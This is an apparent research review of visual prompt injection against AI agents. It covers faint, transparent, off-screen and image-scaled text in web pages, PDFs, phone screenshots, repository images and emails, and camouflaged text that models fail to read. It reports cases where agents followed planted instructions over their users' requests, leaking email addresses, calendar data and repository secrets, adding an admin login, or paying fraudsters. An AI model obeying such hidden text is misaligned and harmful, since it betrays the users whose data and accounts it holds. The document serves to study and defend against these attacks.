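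Both assistants solved the sixth problem when it was in the file, and neither added one when it wasn't. Neither complied with the signature request or visibly answered the question about its identity. Claude said the extra problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and Codex said something similar, so both must have had some information about how the page looked. An agent with access to both the text layer and the page's appearance can at least detect a mismatch between them.

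Howard ran each version only once per assistant. Solving an extra problem is also only mild obedience to the hidden text, since the user had asked for a complete answer sheet. Still, the result suggests that hidden text can add to an agent's work even when the agent rejects more obvious commands in the same file.

*CrackedPDFs* (2026) builds such pairs of files systematically. One file in each pair is harmless, and the other contains an instruction in text that is, for example, white, tiny or outside the visible page. The researchers removed or changed combinations that would have made the instruction obvious to a reader. Text outside the page never appears in an image of the page, so checking the image more carefully would not reveal it.

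### Turning transparent text into faint text

The clearest comparison of the two channels comes from an older paper, *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024), which tested attacks on SeeAct, a web agent that chooses each action in two stages. In the first stage, the model sees only the screenshot and describes what to do next. In the second, it also receives text from the page's code and picks the exact button or field. The researchers added fake fields, with instructions to enter personal information in them, to copies of real web pages and tested them on 177 steps from tasks such as booking a flight.

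SeeAct with GPT-4V typed personal information into fully transparent fake fields in up to 70% of cases when the field was placed just above the real one. At the bottom of the page, the rate was 4% to 18%, depending on the type of field. The screenshot looked normal, so the model correctly planned to enter a name or an email address, but the page's code then led it to the fake field.

A second attack tried to make the agent type out the user's entire request, which could reveal details such as where and when they planned to travel. The agent had no reason to do this unless something changed its plan in the first stage. The attack never succeeded with transparent text, but at 20% opacity GPT-4V typed out the request in up to 16% of cases. The two LLaVA models never did. Liao and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4V being better at reading text and following instructions.

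This is good evidence that the pixels made the difference for GPT-4V, but weaker evidence about text that people cannot see. Black letters at 20% opacity on a white page have a contrast ratio of about 1.6:1, so most people could read them at a reasonable size if they looked straight at them. Liao and colleagues chose the opacity as a compromise between making the text readable to the agent and making it hard for a person to notice, but they report no test with viewers. They also did not try the same instruction at full opacity, so it is unclear whether faintness kept the rate down or GPT-4V usually read the instruction and ignored it.

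Removing all transparent text from the page's code to block the first attack could make an agent fail at ordinary tasks, because many legitimate buttons and menus start out transparent and fade in.

### Faint text on phone screens

Newer models can read much fainter text than this. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, studied five open-source agents that run on a computer and control an Android phone through screenshots. A malicious app on the phone displayed a harmless phrase over the screen at opacities from 2% to 20%. The researchers then tested whether six models could read the phrase, with 20 trials at each opacity:

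| Model | 2% opacity | 5% opacity | 8% to 20% opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GLM-4V | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The phrase contained no instruction, so these results measure reading, not obedience. Claude Opus 4.5 read text at 2% opacity every time, so Claude Opus 4.7 may well have read the text that nearly matched the page colour in Chen and colleagues' tests but not acted on it.

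The claim that people cannot see the text is poorly supported. Zhang and colleagues put the limit of human vision at about 5% opacity and cite Campbell and Robson, but that study found a limit below 1% contrast for the most visible gratings. Opacity also differs from contrast. On a white screen, black letters emit about 4% less light than the background at 2% opacity, 11% less at 5%, and 40% less at 20%. A person looking for large letters on a plain screen could probably see them at every level in the test. Small letters over a busy app would be easier to miss, but the researchers did not test human participants.

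They also tested text that differed from its background in hue but not in brightness. GPT-4o always read the text at a difference of 1 level out of 255, and Claude Opus 4.5 at 2 levels. AutoGLM needed 11 or 15 levels, depending on the hue, to read it every time. Because these experiments test reading directly, they are better evidence that models can read such text than the comparison of encoders with human colour thresholds. Zhang and colleagues describe the differences as imperceptible to people, but again did not test viewers.

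One of their attacks puts text in the corners of a phone screenshot instead of making it faint. Many phones have screens with rounded corners, but a screenshot is a full rectangle, so its corners contain pixels that the phone never displays. All five agents read a short instruction placed there. A person watching the phone could not have seen it, however bold the letters were, but might have spotted it in the saved screenshot. A person therefore needs to look at the agent's own copy of the image to check what the agent has seen.

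The researchers also demonstrated a complete attack on one agent, AppAgent. A barely visible message told the agent to wait, which gave the malicious app time to alter the next screenshot. The agent then followed an instruction in the altered screenshot and ran a command on the user's computer. This shows that the steps can work together, but not how often faint text alone would make an agent obey.

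### Instructions inside product pictures

A malicious app can draw over the whole screen, but a seller on a shopping site may control only the pictures and descriptions of their own products. *AgentTypo* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this more limited attacker on copies of a classified-advertising site, a shop and a Reddit-style forum. The 77 tasks included making the agent report a false email address, add a product to the basket or leave a comment the user had not requested.

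Software chose where and how to place the words in each picture, with the goal of making them easy for other models to read while keeping the picture similar to the original. Another model rewrote the instruction after failed attempts, for up to 20 rounds. An attack counted as successful only if it worked in all three trials.

| Model behind the agent | Words in the picture only | Words in the picture and the page text | Adversarial noise in the picture only |
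|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 44% | 75% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 68% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 73% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37% | 54% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 31% | 52% | 14% |

Words were especially useful when the attacker wanted to convey exact information. They made agents report the wrong email address in 65% of attempts, while noise never did.

However, the picture-only results don't show the effect of the pixels alone, because these agents also received a written caption for every picture on the page, produced by the same model that controlled the agent. If a caption repeated the planted words, the agent also received them as ordinary text. A seller who could not edit the page's text could therefore still get an instruction to the agent as text.

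Li and colleagues used LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look to people, to judge how noticeable the words were. They don't report testing this with human viewers. Giving more weight to subtlety lowered the attack success rate, and they acknowledge that high success rates currently require fairly conspicuous text. They think the attack is still a threat because users may trust the agent and not check the page themselves.

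A smaller model could also read the words. When Li and colleagues used it to caption each picture and block any that contained instructions, the attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from 68% to 21%.

An attacker who controls only an advertising slot can also do without text. In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated ordinary-looking pictures whose pixels pushed a web agent towards a chosen action. The method is closer to adversarial noise than to low-visibility text, and it requires access to the internals of an open model. Still, it means that checking a picture for writing cannot rule out every attack.

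### Instructions in plain view

*VPI-Bench* placed instructions openly in pop-ups, chat messages and emails on replicas of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The 306 cases included attempts to make agents leak private files, delete data and send messages. The researchers accept that people would usually spot such text easily, but assume that the user has handed the task to the agent and isn't watching.

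They tested six models in a browser agent and two Claude models in Anthropic's computer-use agent, which can also open files and run commands. These are the shares of cases in which the agent completed the attacker's task:

| Agent and model | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Computer-use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
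| Browser, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Browser, GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Browser, GPT-4o | 87.7% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Browser, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Browser, Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| Browser, DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

The browser agents' high rates are weak evidence about vision, because the instructions were also in the page's code. DeepSeek-V3, which accepts only text, still completed most of the attacks on four of the five sites. The computer-use agent worked from screenshots, so its results are better evidence that models follow instructions they see on a screen.

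Claude Sonnet 3.7 appears in both groups, but comparing its two rows doesn't isolate the effect of the channel. The computer-use agent faced different cases, many of which required access to the user's files, and had extra defences from Anthropic. The computer-use agent did much better than the browser agent on the shopping, travel and news sites, but worse on Messenger.

Agents were much more likely to follow the attacker's instruction when it fitted the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the user asked for a summary of them. The replying agent was already writing and sending messages, so sending another differed little from what it was doing. The same may apply to Howard's quiz, where an extra algebra problem fitted the assignment but a request for a signature didn't.

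Newer models have replaced all of those tested in *VPI-Bench*, but Chen and colleagues' results for full-contrast text show that visible instructions still work.

### Whether faintness or absence hides the text

None of these experiments measured how often an agent's user noticed the text. *VPI-Bench* assumes that the user is not watching. Liao and colleagues point out that attackers can write their instructions openly when an agent doesn't show the user the pages it visits.

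How much fading an instruction helps to hide it depends on how often the user looks at the pages an agent visits. Suppose a user looks at one in 20 pages, and on those pages always spots a bold instruction but spots a faint one only a fifth of the time. They would miss 95% of the bold instructions and 99% of the faint ones, so fading the text would make little difference. If the same user looked at every page, they would miss none of the bold instructions and 80% of the faint ones.

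Fading the text can also make the attack less effective, as it did against GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in Chen and colleagues' tests. Bold text would work better against an unsupervised agent running either model. Faint text in a screenshot makes most sense when someone might be watching and the model still follows it. Text hidden in the page's code avoids this trade-off, because hiding it from people doesn't make it harder for the model to read.

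A user who returns at the end of a task may find nothing wrong. In the 2024 experiments, the fake field disappeared after the agent filled it in, and the agent nearly always continued the original task correctly. The agent may not warn the user either. On the email site in *VPI-Bench*, the two computer-use agents identified the instruction as an attack in fewer than 16% of cases.

Having a person watch the agent would not always help. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, a malicious app covered the messaging service WeChat with a copy of its login screen, and all five agents entered the user's credentials in all 20 trials. Nothing on the screen was faint, and a person might have found the login request just as convincing.

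A second model could check the page for such text instead. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, tested six models as guards for a web agent. Given a user's request and a screenshot, the guard had to decide whether any text on the page would divert the agent from the request, and mark where that text was. The test used 9,954 pairs of requests and screenshots, with text added to real web pages. The best guard, GPT-5.6-luna, detected about 72% of the diverting instructions and marked the right place for 64%.

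The location a model marks matters if a person has to confirm the warning. Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout were almost equally good at ranking dangerous pages above safe ones, but Qwen detected and correctly located 43% of the instructions, compared with only 5% for Llama. A user who followed Llama's warning would usually look at the wrong part of the page and could easily miss the instruction, even if it were in bold text.

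A guard can also respond to added text regardless of what the text says. Li, Fan and Zhuang trained a detector on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-VL-7B as it processed screenshots with and without a malicious banner. The detector scored 0.998 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. However, it could not reliably distinguish the malicious banner from one in the same place and style that contained gibberish. Such a detector might flag many harmless banners, and its score on clearly visible banners does not show how well it would detect faint text.

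## Faint text found in deployed products and in the wild

Researchers running an experiment can choose what the model receives and count failed attempts, but people testing a finished product from outside usually cannot. Their disclosures are good evidence that an attack route worked on a named product on a certain date, but rarely include a success rate or a test of whether people would have noticed the text. Field surveys measure how often people plant hidden instructions in real pages and documents, but usually cannot show whether a model obeyed them.

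### Faint text in a Comet screenshot

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can open pages and act on them with the user's own logins. Users can also take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib report that the assistant obeyed instructions written in faint light blue on yellow in such a screenshot. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published the details on 21 October.

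Willison's blog post *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes the demonstration. The page contained a picture of a yellow wall with shuttered windows, and the user asked who the author was. Following the planted text, the assistant went to the user's account page to find their email address, then to an outside website with the address attached. This is direct evidence that an assistant in a product people were using obeyed planted text. A wall is the kind of even surface that researchers chose for their text in the photograph experiments.

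There is less evidence about what people can see. Chaikin and Sahib call the text hard to see in one place and imperceptible in another, and they give no colour values, letter size or test with viewers. A contrast ratio would not show whether people could see the text either, because pale blue and yellow can have almost equal luminance and still differ in hue. In the screenshot that Willison describes, the assistant mentioned the planted steps in its panel, so a user who read it closely could also have found them there.

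Chaikin and Sahib could not tell how the words got from the picture to the model, because Comet's code is not public. They thought separate character-recognition software might have extracted the text. If so, that software determined how faint the text could be and still get through, and Perplexity could have scanned the extracted words before the model received them. Extraction can also give planted words more influence, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the image-editing tests. If the model read the words directly from the pixels, there was no extracted text to scan.

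The disclosure timeline lists no reply from Perplexity, no fix and no retest. Willison was also unsure whether Perplexity had fixed the problem. The finding therefore describes Comet as it was in October 2025 and is weak evidence about the current version.

In the post's other finding, the AI browser Fellou followed instructions that were plainly visible on a web page, not faint. The user only had to ask the browser to visit the page. According to Willison, Fellou then sent the page's content to its model, opened the user's Gmail account and leaked private data. Brave reported this to Fellou on 20 August 2025, and the post records no fix for it either. Chaikin and Sahib add that Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions. The case is therefore evidence that a browser acted on instructions in a web page, but not that its model could read text a person would miss.

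### An image that changes when it shrinks

In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed a way to show a person and a model different pictures from the same file. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes images that look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions after a service shrinks them.

When software shrinks an image, it calculates each new pixel from several old ones, sometimes giving some more weight than others. Fine detail that looks like nothing at full size can become a coarse pattern in the smaller copy. This effect, called aliasing, also makes striped shirts shimmer on television. Someone who knows how a service shrinks images can design the fine detail so that the pattern forms text.

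The letters have much stronger contrast in the small copy, and a person who saw that copy could read them too, so this works even if the model's vision is no better than a person's. Zooming in on the original does not help, because the writing only appears when the image gets smaller. Resizing had the opposite effect in the earlier example of a 4K screenshot, where it erased small letters that a person could read in the original file.

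Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on these products:

| Product | What the user could see |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, a command-line tool | No preview of the image |
| Vertex AI Studio, with a Gemini model | The full-size image, not the model's copy |
| Genspark, an AI agent service | An image that did not match the model's input |
| Gemini's web interface, Gemini's API through another command-line tool, and Google Assistant on an Android phone | Not described separately |

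The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI. A user uploaded a picture that looked ordinary, and the model followed instructions hidden in it and emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. This worked because the tool was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications, with a default configuration that approved every action without asking the user to confirm.

Trail of Bits first had to work out how each product shrank images, because software libraries do this differently. An image made for one product might therefore fail on another, or stop working after an update. The firm considers the problem widespread, but its post contains no success rates.

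It also records no fix by Google or Genspark. Trail of Bits recommended that services stop shrinking images and limit the size of uploads instead. If a service has to shrink an image, the firm recommends showing users the copy that the model receives, even in command-line tools. OpenAI's default for GPT-6 Astra is close to the first recommendation, because it keeps nearly all images at their original size and rejects any that are too large. But OpenAI's products were not on the list, so this isn't evidence that an affected company changed anything.

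### InkJect: faint text in repository images

Coding agents often look through a project's files before writing anything, and those files can include images. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) relays an announcement from DeepKeep, which sells security products for AI systems. DeepKeep had placed near-invisible instructions, such as white text on white, in images in a public code repository. When a user asked a model to build something based on that repository, the model opened an image and followed the instructions in it.

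In one test, a developer asked a model for a basic information page on a website. The model also added a member login system with administrator credentials, which would have given an attacker full access to the site. DeepKeep named GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible and disclosed the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic. Davison's article, dated 2 July 2026, mentions no response from either company.

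The website test is a plausible example of obedience, but the announcement gives others little basis for judging how serious the problem is. In the announcement, DeepKeep says that success rates varied between models but doesn't report the rates, the number of attempts, or whether anyone tried the same instructions in bold type. If the models read the letters from the picture, the white must have differed slightly from the background, but DeepKeep doesn't specify by how much.

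DeepKeep calls this a new class of vulnerability, although Goodside's white square used the same basic idea in 2023. The company's newer claim is that tilting or distorting the text hid it from character-recognition scanners while the models could still read it. That is possible, but distortion can also make an attack less effective, as rotation did for three of the four models in the tests of harmful requests.

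DeepKeep also found that models followed instructions in images that they would have flagged and refused as text. Controlled tests usually found the opposite, with most models obeying planted commands less often in page images than in text. Both results can be true, because agents are more likely to follow planted instructions that fit the task, and an extra login page looks like part of a web developer's job.

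### Ghostcommit: text that nobody opened

Nine days later, on 11 July 2026, Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed an attack on coding agents that did not need faint text. They called it Ghostcommit, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. An attacker proposes a change to a project that adds an ordinary image and a file of coding conventions that refers to the image. If the change is accepted, an agent working on a later task may open the image and follow the instructions in it. In the demonstration, the agent copied the project's passwords and keys, in disguised form, into its code, where the attacker could collect them.

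The attack relies on people and review software not opening the picture. Code review pages show text changes line by line but list an image only as an added file. AI review tools such as Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit skip images by default, so their models never receive the text, though they may be able to read it.

The researchers also examined 6,480 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, from 300 of the most active public repositories. They found that 73% of the accepted requests reached the main version of the code without substantive review by a person or a bot. Without such review, it makes no difference whether the writing in an image is faint or bold. But the figure covers changes of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often a project would accept an image from a stranger, or how many human reviewers would open one.

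Ghostcommit also provides a rare comparison of the same model in different products. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet read the image and leaked the secrets in the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity. In Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, the same model read the instructions but refused to follow them, explaining that leaking secrets was inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried.

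The model therefore refused in Claude Code even though it could read the text. The tool determines which files the model opens, what it treats as trustworthy and what other instructions it receives, and any of these could have caused the difference. This also makes DeepKeep's list of susceptible models harder to interpret, because a claim that Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeys hidden instructions needs to name the tool it was running in.

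Both InkJect and Ghostcommit were demonstrations by researchers, and neither Davison nor Malwarebytes mentions a real victim.

### Hidden instructions on real web pages

In 2026, several groups searched real-world material for hidden instructions. They found nearly all of them in page code or extracted text, and no group reported a faint instruction that an attacker had drawn in the pixels of an image. This is weak evidence that such images are rare, because the largest searches examined only text.

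Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. After adding some other sources and checking the matches, they confirmed 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in places that browsers never display, such as HTML comments and the headers that a server sends before the page.

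For instructions in the displayed part of a page, the researchers loaded the page in a browser and recorded what hid the text. The categories overlap. The last column, which follows from how browsers draw pages, gives the likely result for an agent that works from screenshots:

| What hid the text | Instructions | Sites | Legible in a screenshot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast ratio below 4.5:1 | 2,397 | 54 | Possibly, unless the colours are identical |
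| Another element covering it | 1,860 | 37 | No, if fully covered |
| Position outside the visible area | 1,802 | 131 | Only if the agent scrolls to it |
| Type of 1 pixel or less | 1,358 | 11 | No |
| Element no more than 1 pixel wide or high | 851 | 27 | No |
| Display switched off | 281 | 18 | No |
| Zero opacity | 20 | 3 | No |

Only the first row is likely to include low-visibility text that a model could read from pixels. That row counts text as hidden if its contrast is below the accessibility minimum, so a mid-grey sentence on white would qualify. The 2,397 instructions could therefore range from text that exactly matches its background, which would be invisible in a screenshot, to text that is only slightly pale.

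Most of the instructions had no obvious victim. Many told AI systems to output nonsense, while others tried to stop them from copying content or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 asked for secrets or other private data. Khodayari and colleagues also tested 13 models in 5,200 trials, asking them to summarise pages containing such instructions. The models followed the embedded instructions at most 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the input preserved the page's structure.

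A few sites try to steal money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two such campaigns, both found by the security company Zscaler. One used a fake documentation page for a programming library, with instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by sending cryptocurrency. The other impersonated a cryptocurrency service and included instructions for agents to treat it as the real one. Both hid their instructions in off-screen text or metadata, so a screenshot would normally not contain them.

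Zscaler tested the sites on its own agent with 26 models, four of which made the fraudulent payment. On the second site, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake service legitimate, but only when they had no trusted information about the real one. The article reports no actual victims. The first site also tried to trick human developers, so hiding text from people was only part of the scheme.

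### Hidden instructions on GitHub

GitHub, the main website for sharing code, is a natural target for hidden instructions because agents there often have access to passwords and can run commands. Nakibly and Babo (*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, 2026) searched about 143 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments for text that GitHub does not display but an agent receives. They confirmed 2,281 items that addressed AI systems and classed only 43 of those as attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items searched.

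Two thirds of the hidden messages came from projects coordinating their own agents. Others asked a project's AI reviewer to write in Japanese, or told contributors' agents not to fill in a section meant for people. Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets such as access tokens. One was in what looked like an ordinary crash report to Google's Gemini CLI project. The other 24 attacks tried to use the agent for other purposes or make it approve something it should have rejected.

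A model labelled 1,019 of the items that reached the final review as attacks. The researchers agreed with only 32 of those labels, and they found 11 more attacks that the model had put in another category. Surveys that rely on automatic labels could therefore greatly overstate how common these attacks are.

All 2,281 messages were in HTML comments, notes in a page's code that browsers never display, because the researchers searched those items for nothing else. They searched more broadly in the introductory README files of two million popular projects, including for white text made with LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas. They found such text in 29 projects, but none of it addressed an AI system. Of 107 projects with README text aimed at AI systems, 105 used HTML comments.

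The search could not have found a case like InkJect or Ghostcommit because it did not examine images or the separate files where projects keep instructions for agents. An HTML comment is also invisible on the page and takes no skill to write, so attackers who can use one have little reason to use faint text.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none succeeded after the researchers removed the HTML comments. These results don't show whether any attack worked on GitHub itself, though the researchers did see one real agent obey a harmless hidden request to identify the tool and model it was using.

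### Phishing emails and résumés

Phishing emails can also contain hidden text. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described messages that tried to deceive both the recipient and the AI assistant that summarises their inbox (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The recipient got an attachment that led to malware or stolen passwords. The hidden instructions could make the assistant describe the message as genuine or urgent, so that someone who had ignored it might go back and open it.

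The usual hiding places were HTML comments, text made invisible by the email's styling, encoded data and zero-width characters. None of these requires a model to read faint letters in an image. Barracuda did not disclose how common the campaign was, and the article gives no count of people harmed. The company recommends removing hidden elements before an email reaches an AI system, but this would not remove words drawn in an attached picture.

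Hidden text seems to be much more common in résumés. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found hidden text meant to influence screening software in about 1% (roughly 2,000). More than 90% of these contained no instruction. Applicants had added lists of skills or invented experience, which could help with keyword searches as well as with a model. Most therefore differed from Feldman's 2023 résumé, which contained an instruction for GPT-4V.

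The typical methods were text in the background colour and extremely small type. These work because screening software extracts the characters stored in the PDF. If the page were instead converted to an image at 130 dots per inch, one-point type would be about 2 pixels tall, far too small for any current model to read.

One of the study's two detectors had a stricter colour rule than the web survey. It flagged text whose colour was within 15 units of the background, measured as a distance across the red, green and blue values. For grey text on white, that means a difference of at most 8 levels, or a contrast ratio of about 1.07:1. Its size rule was looser, flagging any type smaller than 4 points. A language model then judged whether the applicant had hidden the flagged text deliberately. The study counted documents and didn't measure whether hidden text got anyone an interview.

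The other detector gave a vision-language model an image of each page and the extracted text, and asked it to find words that were missing from the image. The model was meant to stand in for a human reader. This method works for text that leaves no trace in the image, but it could fail for faint text. In the phone-screenshot experiments, several models reliably read words at 2% opacity. A model that can read such words in a résumé might treat them as visible, even if a recruiter would overlook them.

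## Camouflaged text that people read and models miss

People can often read words formed by broad areas of light and dark in a picture, especially from a distance, but models usually miss them. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known picture of smartly dressed people walking along a busy city street at night. From further away, their clothes form the word "OBEY".

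Such pictures work like hybrid images, which combine two patterns with different spatial frequencies. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006) showed in *Hybrid images* that what people see in one depends on their distance from it. From farther away, the fine detail becomes too small to see and the coarse pattern remains. Squinting has a similar effect because it blurs the fine detail.

Shrinking the picture also works. An image reduced to one eighth of its width and viewed from 60 centimetres looks the same size as the original viewed from 4.8 metres. Each pixel in the smaller copy averages a block of about 8 × 8 original pixels, so thin lines and small textures fade into their surroundings. A hidden letter 100 pixels tall shrinks to about 12 pixels, which is still well above the 5 or so that current models need for crisp black type.

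### Hidden words in generated scenes

*SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, June 2025) introduced HC-Bench, a set of 112 computer-generated scenes. Half contain a hidden word, in the Latin alphabet or another script such as Chinese, and half contain a hidden object such as a face or an animal. Eleven models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered questions about what the pictures contained.

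Nine of the models found none of the 56 hidden words, and the other two found one each. Telling the models to zoom or adjust the contrast didn't help, nor did showing them solved examples. Even when the question named the hidden word and asked whether it was there, no model recognised more than three. But when the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, accuracy rose to between 91% and 100% for both words and objects.

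Li and colleagues did not test people on these pictures, but two later studies tested people on similar ones. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, hid letters, digits and Chinese characters in realistic scenes and in plain textures such as stripes or noise. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) hid English words and phrases in scenes for *GestaltBench*, the newest of these studies.

| Hidden text | People | Best model |
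|---|---|---|
| Characters in textures (Tu and colleagues) | 99.5% | 28.5% (GLM-4.5V) |
| Characters in realistic scenes (Tu and colleagues) | 99.0% | 5.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Words in scenes (Pu and colleagues) | 82.9% | 8.4% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Phrases in scenes (Pu and colleagues) | 88.6% | 17.5% (Llama 4 Maverick and LLaVA-Next) |

The ten people in Tu and colleagues' study sometimes noticed the background first, then squinted or moved back to see the characters. The human scores therefore show what people can read when they know there is something to find. The human scores in *GestaltBench* are also imprecise, because seven people each saw only a few pictures of each kind.

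Unlike ordinary print, hidden characters were often harder for models to read when they were larger. In textured images, Gemini 2.5 Pro read 74% of the small characters, 17% of the medium ones and 2% of the large ones. Enlarging a hidden message can therefore make it harder for a model to find, even as it becomes easier for people to read from across a room.

Models have more trouble with some kinds of altered text than with others. When Pu and colleagues covered parts of the letters, Gemini 3.5 Flash read 78% of the phrases, while people read 63%. GLM-5V-Turbo also read mirrored writing much better than people did.

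Newer models were not consistently better at finding hidden words. GPT-4o found 4.6% of the words and 7.9% of the phrases in *GestaltBench*, while the newer GPT-5.5 found 2.0% and 0.9%. For these scores, the models were asked to describe each picture in detail, whereas people answered a more direct question. Three models also answered the questions on one of the human test forms. They scored between 18% and 30% across all twelve kinds of task, while the two people who took that form averaged 67%.

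### Two texts in the same place

A missed hidden message is harder to notice when the image also contains decoy text, because the model's transcript looks complete. DecoyBench, the test set in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (September 2026), contains 300 such images. They use Decoy Font, a typeface released in July 2026 that draws two letters at each position, one in thin outline and the other in soft shading. The two texts in an image have the same number of words and characters. For example, the outline might read "SORRY ROBOT" while the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN".

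Ten people each viewed a fifth of the images, with two people per image, and typed what they could read. They had no limit on time or viewing distance. At 512 × 512 pixels, they read the shaded text correctly in 96.3% of the images and both texts in 96.0%. The six models were recent versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, each tested with two prompts. One prompt asked for all the text in the image. The other explained that there were two texts and told the model to ignore the outlines and read the shading.

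| Model | Outline, 512 pixels | Shading, 512 pixels | Shading, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.0% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94.0% | 0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.3% | 0.3% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.7% | 1.0% | 97.3% |

The table gives the results with the more detailed prompt. With the simpler prompt, no model read any of the shaded texts in full at 512 pixels. At 64 pixels, the models read between 93.7% and 100% of them across both prompts, about as well as people, who read 98.7%.

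Telling the Gemini models about the shaded text made them much more likely to report a second text, but what they reported was nearly always wrong. Sometimes they got a few letters right and guessed the rest, but more often the answer was unrelated to the shading. A moderator who asks a model to look harder may therefore get a plausible message that is not in the image. The Claude models nearly always reported only one text.

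The test used one typeface and only English text. It also never showed the shading without the outlines, so it doesn't establish whether the models would have read the soft letters at full size if the outlines had been absent.

### Images from a moderation system

Generated test images may differ from those that people use to get around a website's rules. For *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* (October 2026), Peng, Huang and colleagues collected 1,076 images, mostly profile photos, from a working moderation system. The broad shapes in these images spell out web addresses, contact details and slogans, usually in a mixture of Chinese characters and Latin letters. The researchers call this squint text and the collection SquintBench.

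They scored transcripts with ANLS, which gives partial credit for nearly correct text. For a single piece of text, the score is

100 × (1 − d / n)

where d is the number of single-character changes needed to correct the transcript and n is the length of the longer text. In the standard version, the score drops to zero if about half or more of the characters are wrong. A transcript with one error in a ten-character web address scores 90, although the address would no longer work.

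| Reader | ANLS on the original images |
|---|---|
| Six people | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 |

The gap is far too large to be a scoring accident, but two features of the test may have raised the human score. Human annotators wrote the reference answers, so the six people would not lose points for text that nobody could read. The six also knew they were meant to transcribe text, unlike someone glancing at a profile photo.

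GPT-6 Astra's low score may partly reflect a technical problem rather than poor vision. For 561 of the images, it replied that it could not read the text or could not view the image. Without those replies, its average would be about 17, close to Gemini's.

If a model replies that an image is unreadable, a moderation system can have a person check it. An empty transcript looks the same as the correct answer for a photo without text. Claude and Gemini each returned an empty transcript for about 40% of the images. In other cases they returned text too inaccurate to earn any credit.

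Language explains part of the ranking. Claude Opus 5 and the small Qwen model both scored about 33 on Latin letters, but Claude scored 14 on Chinese characters and Qwen scored 24. All the models did poorly in both scripts.

None of these studies tested Gemini 4 or the newest versions of Claude and GPT. The results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 suggest that general progress had not closed the gap between models and people by the time of the SquintBench tests. A later model could do better, particularly if its developer trained it on images with camouflaged text.

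### Does shrinking the image solve the problem?

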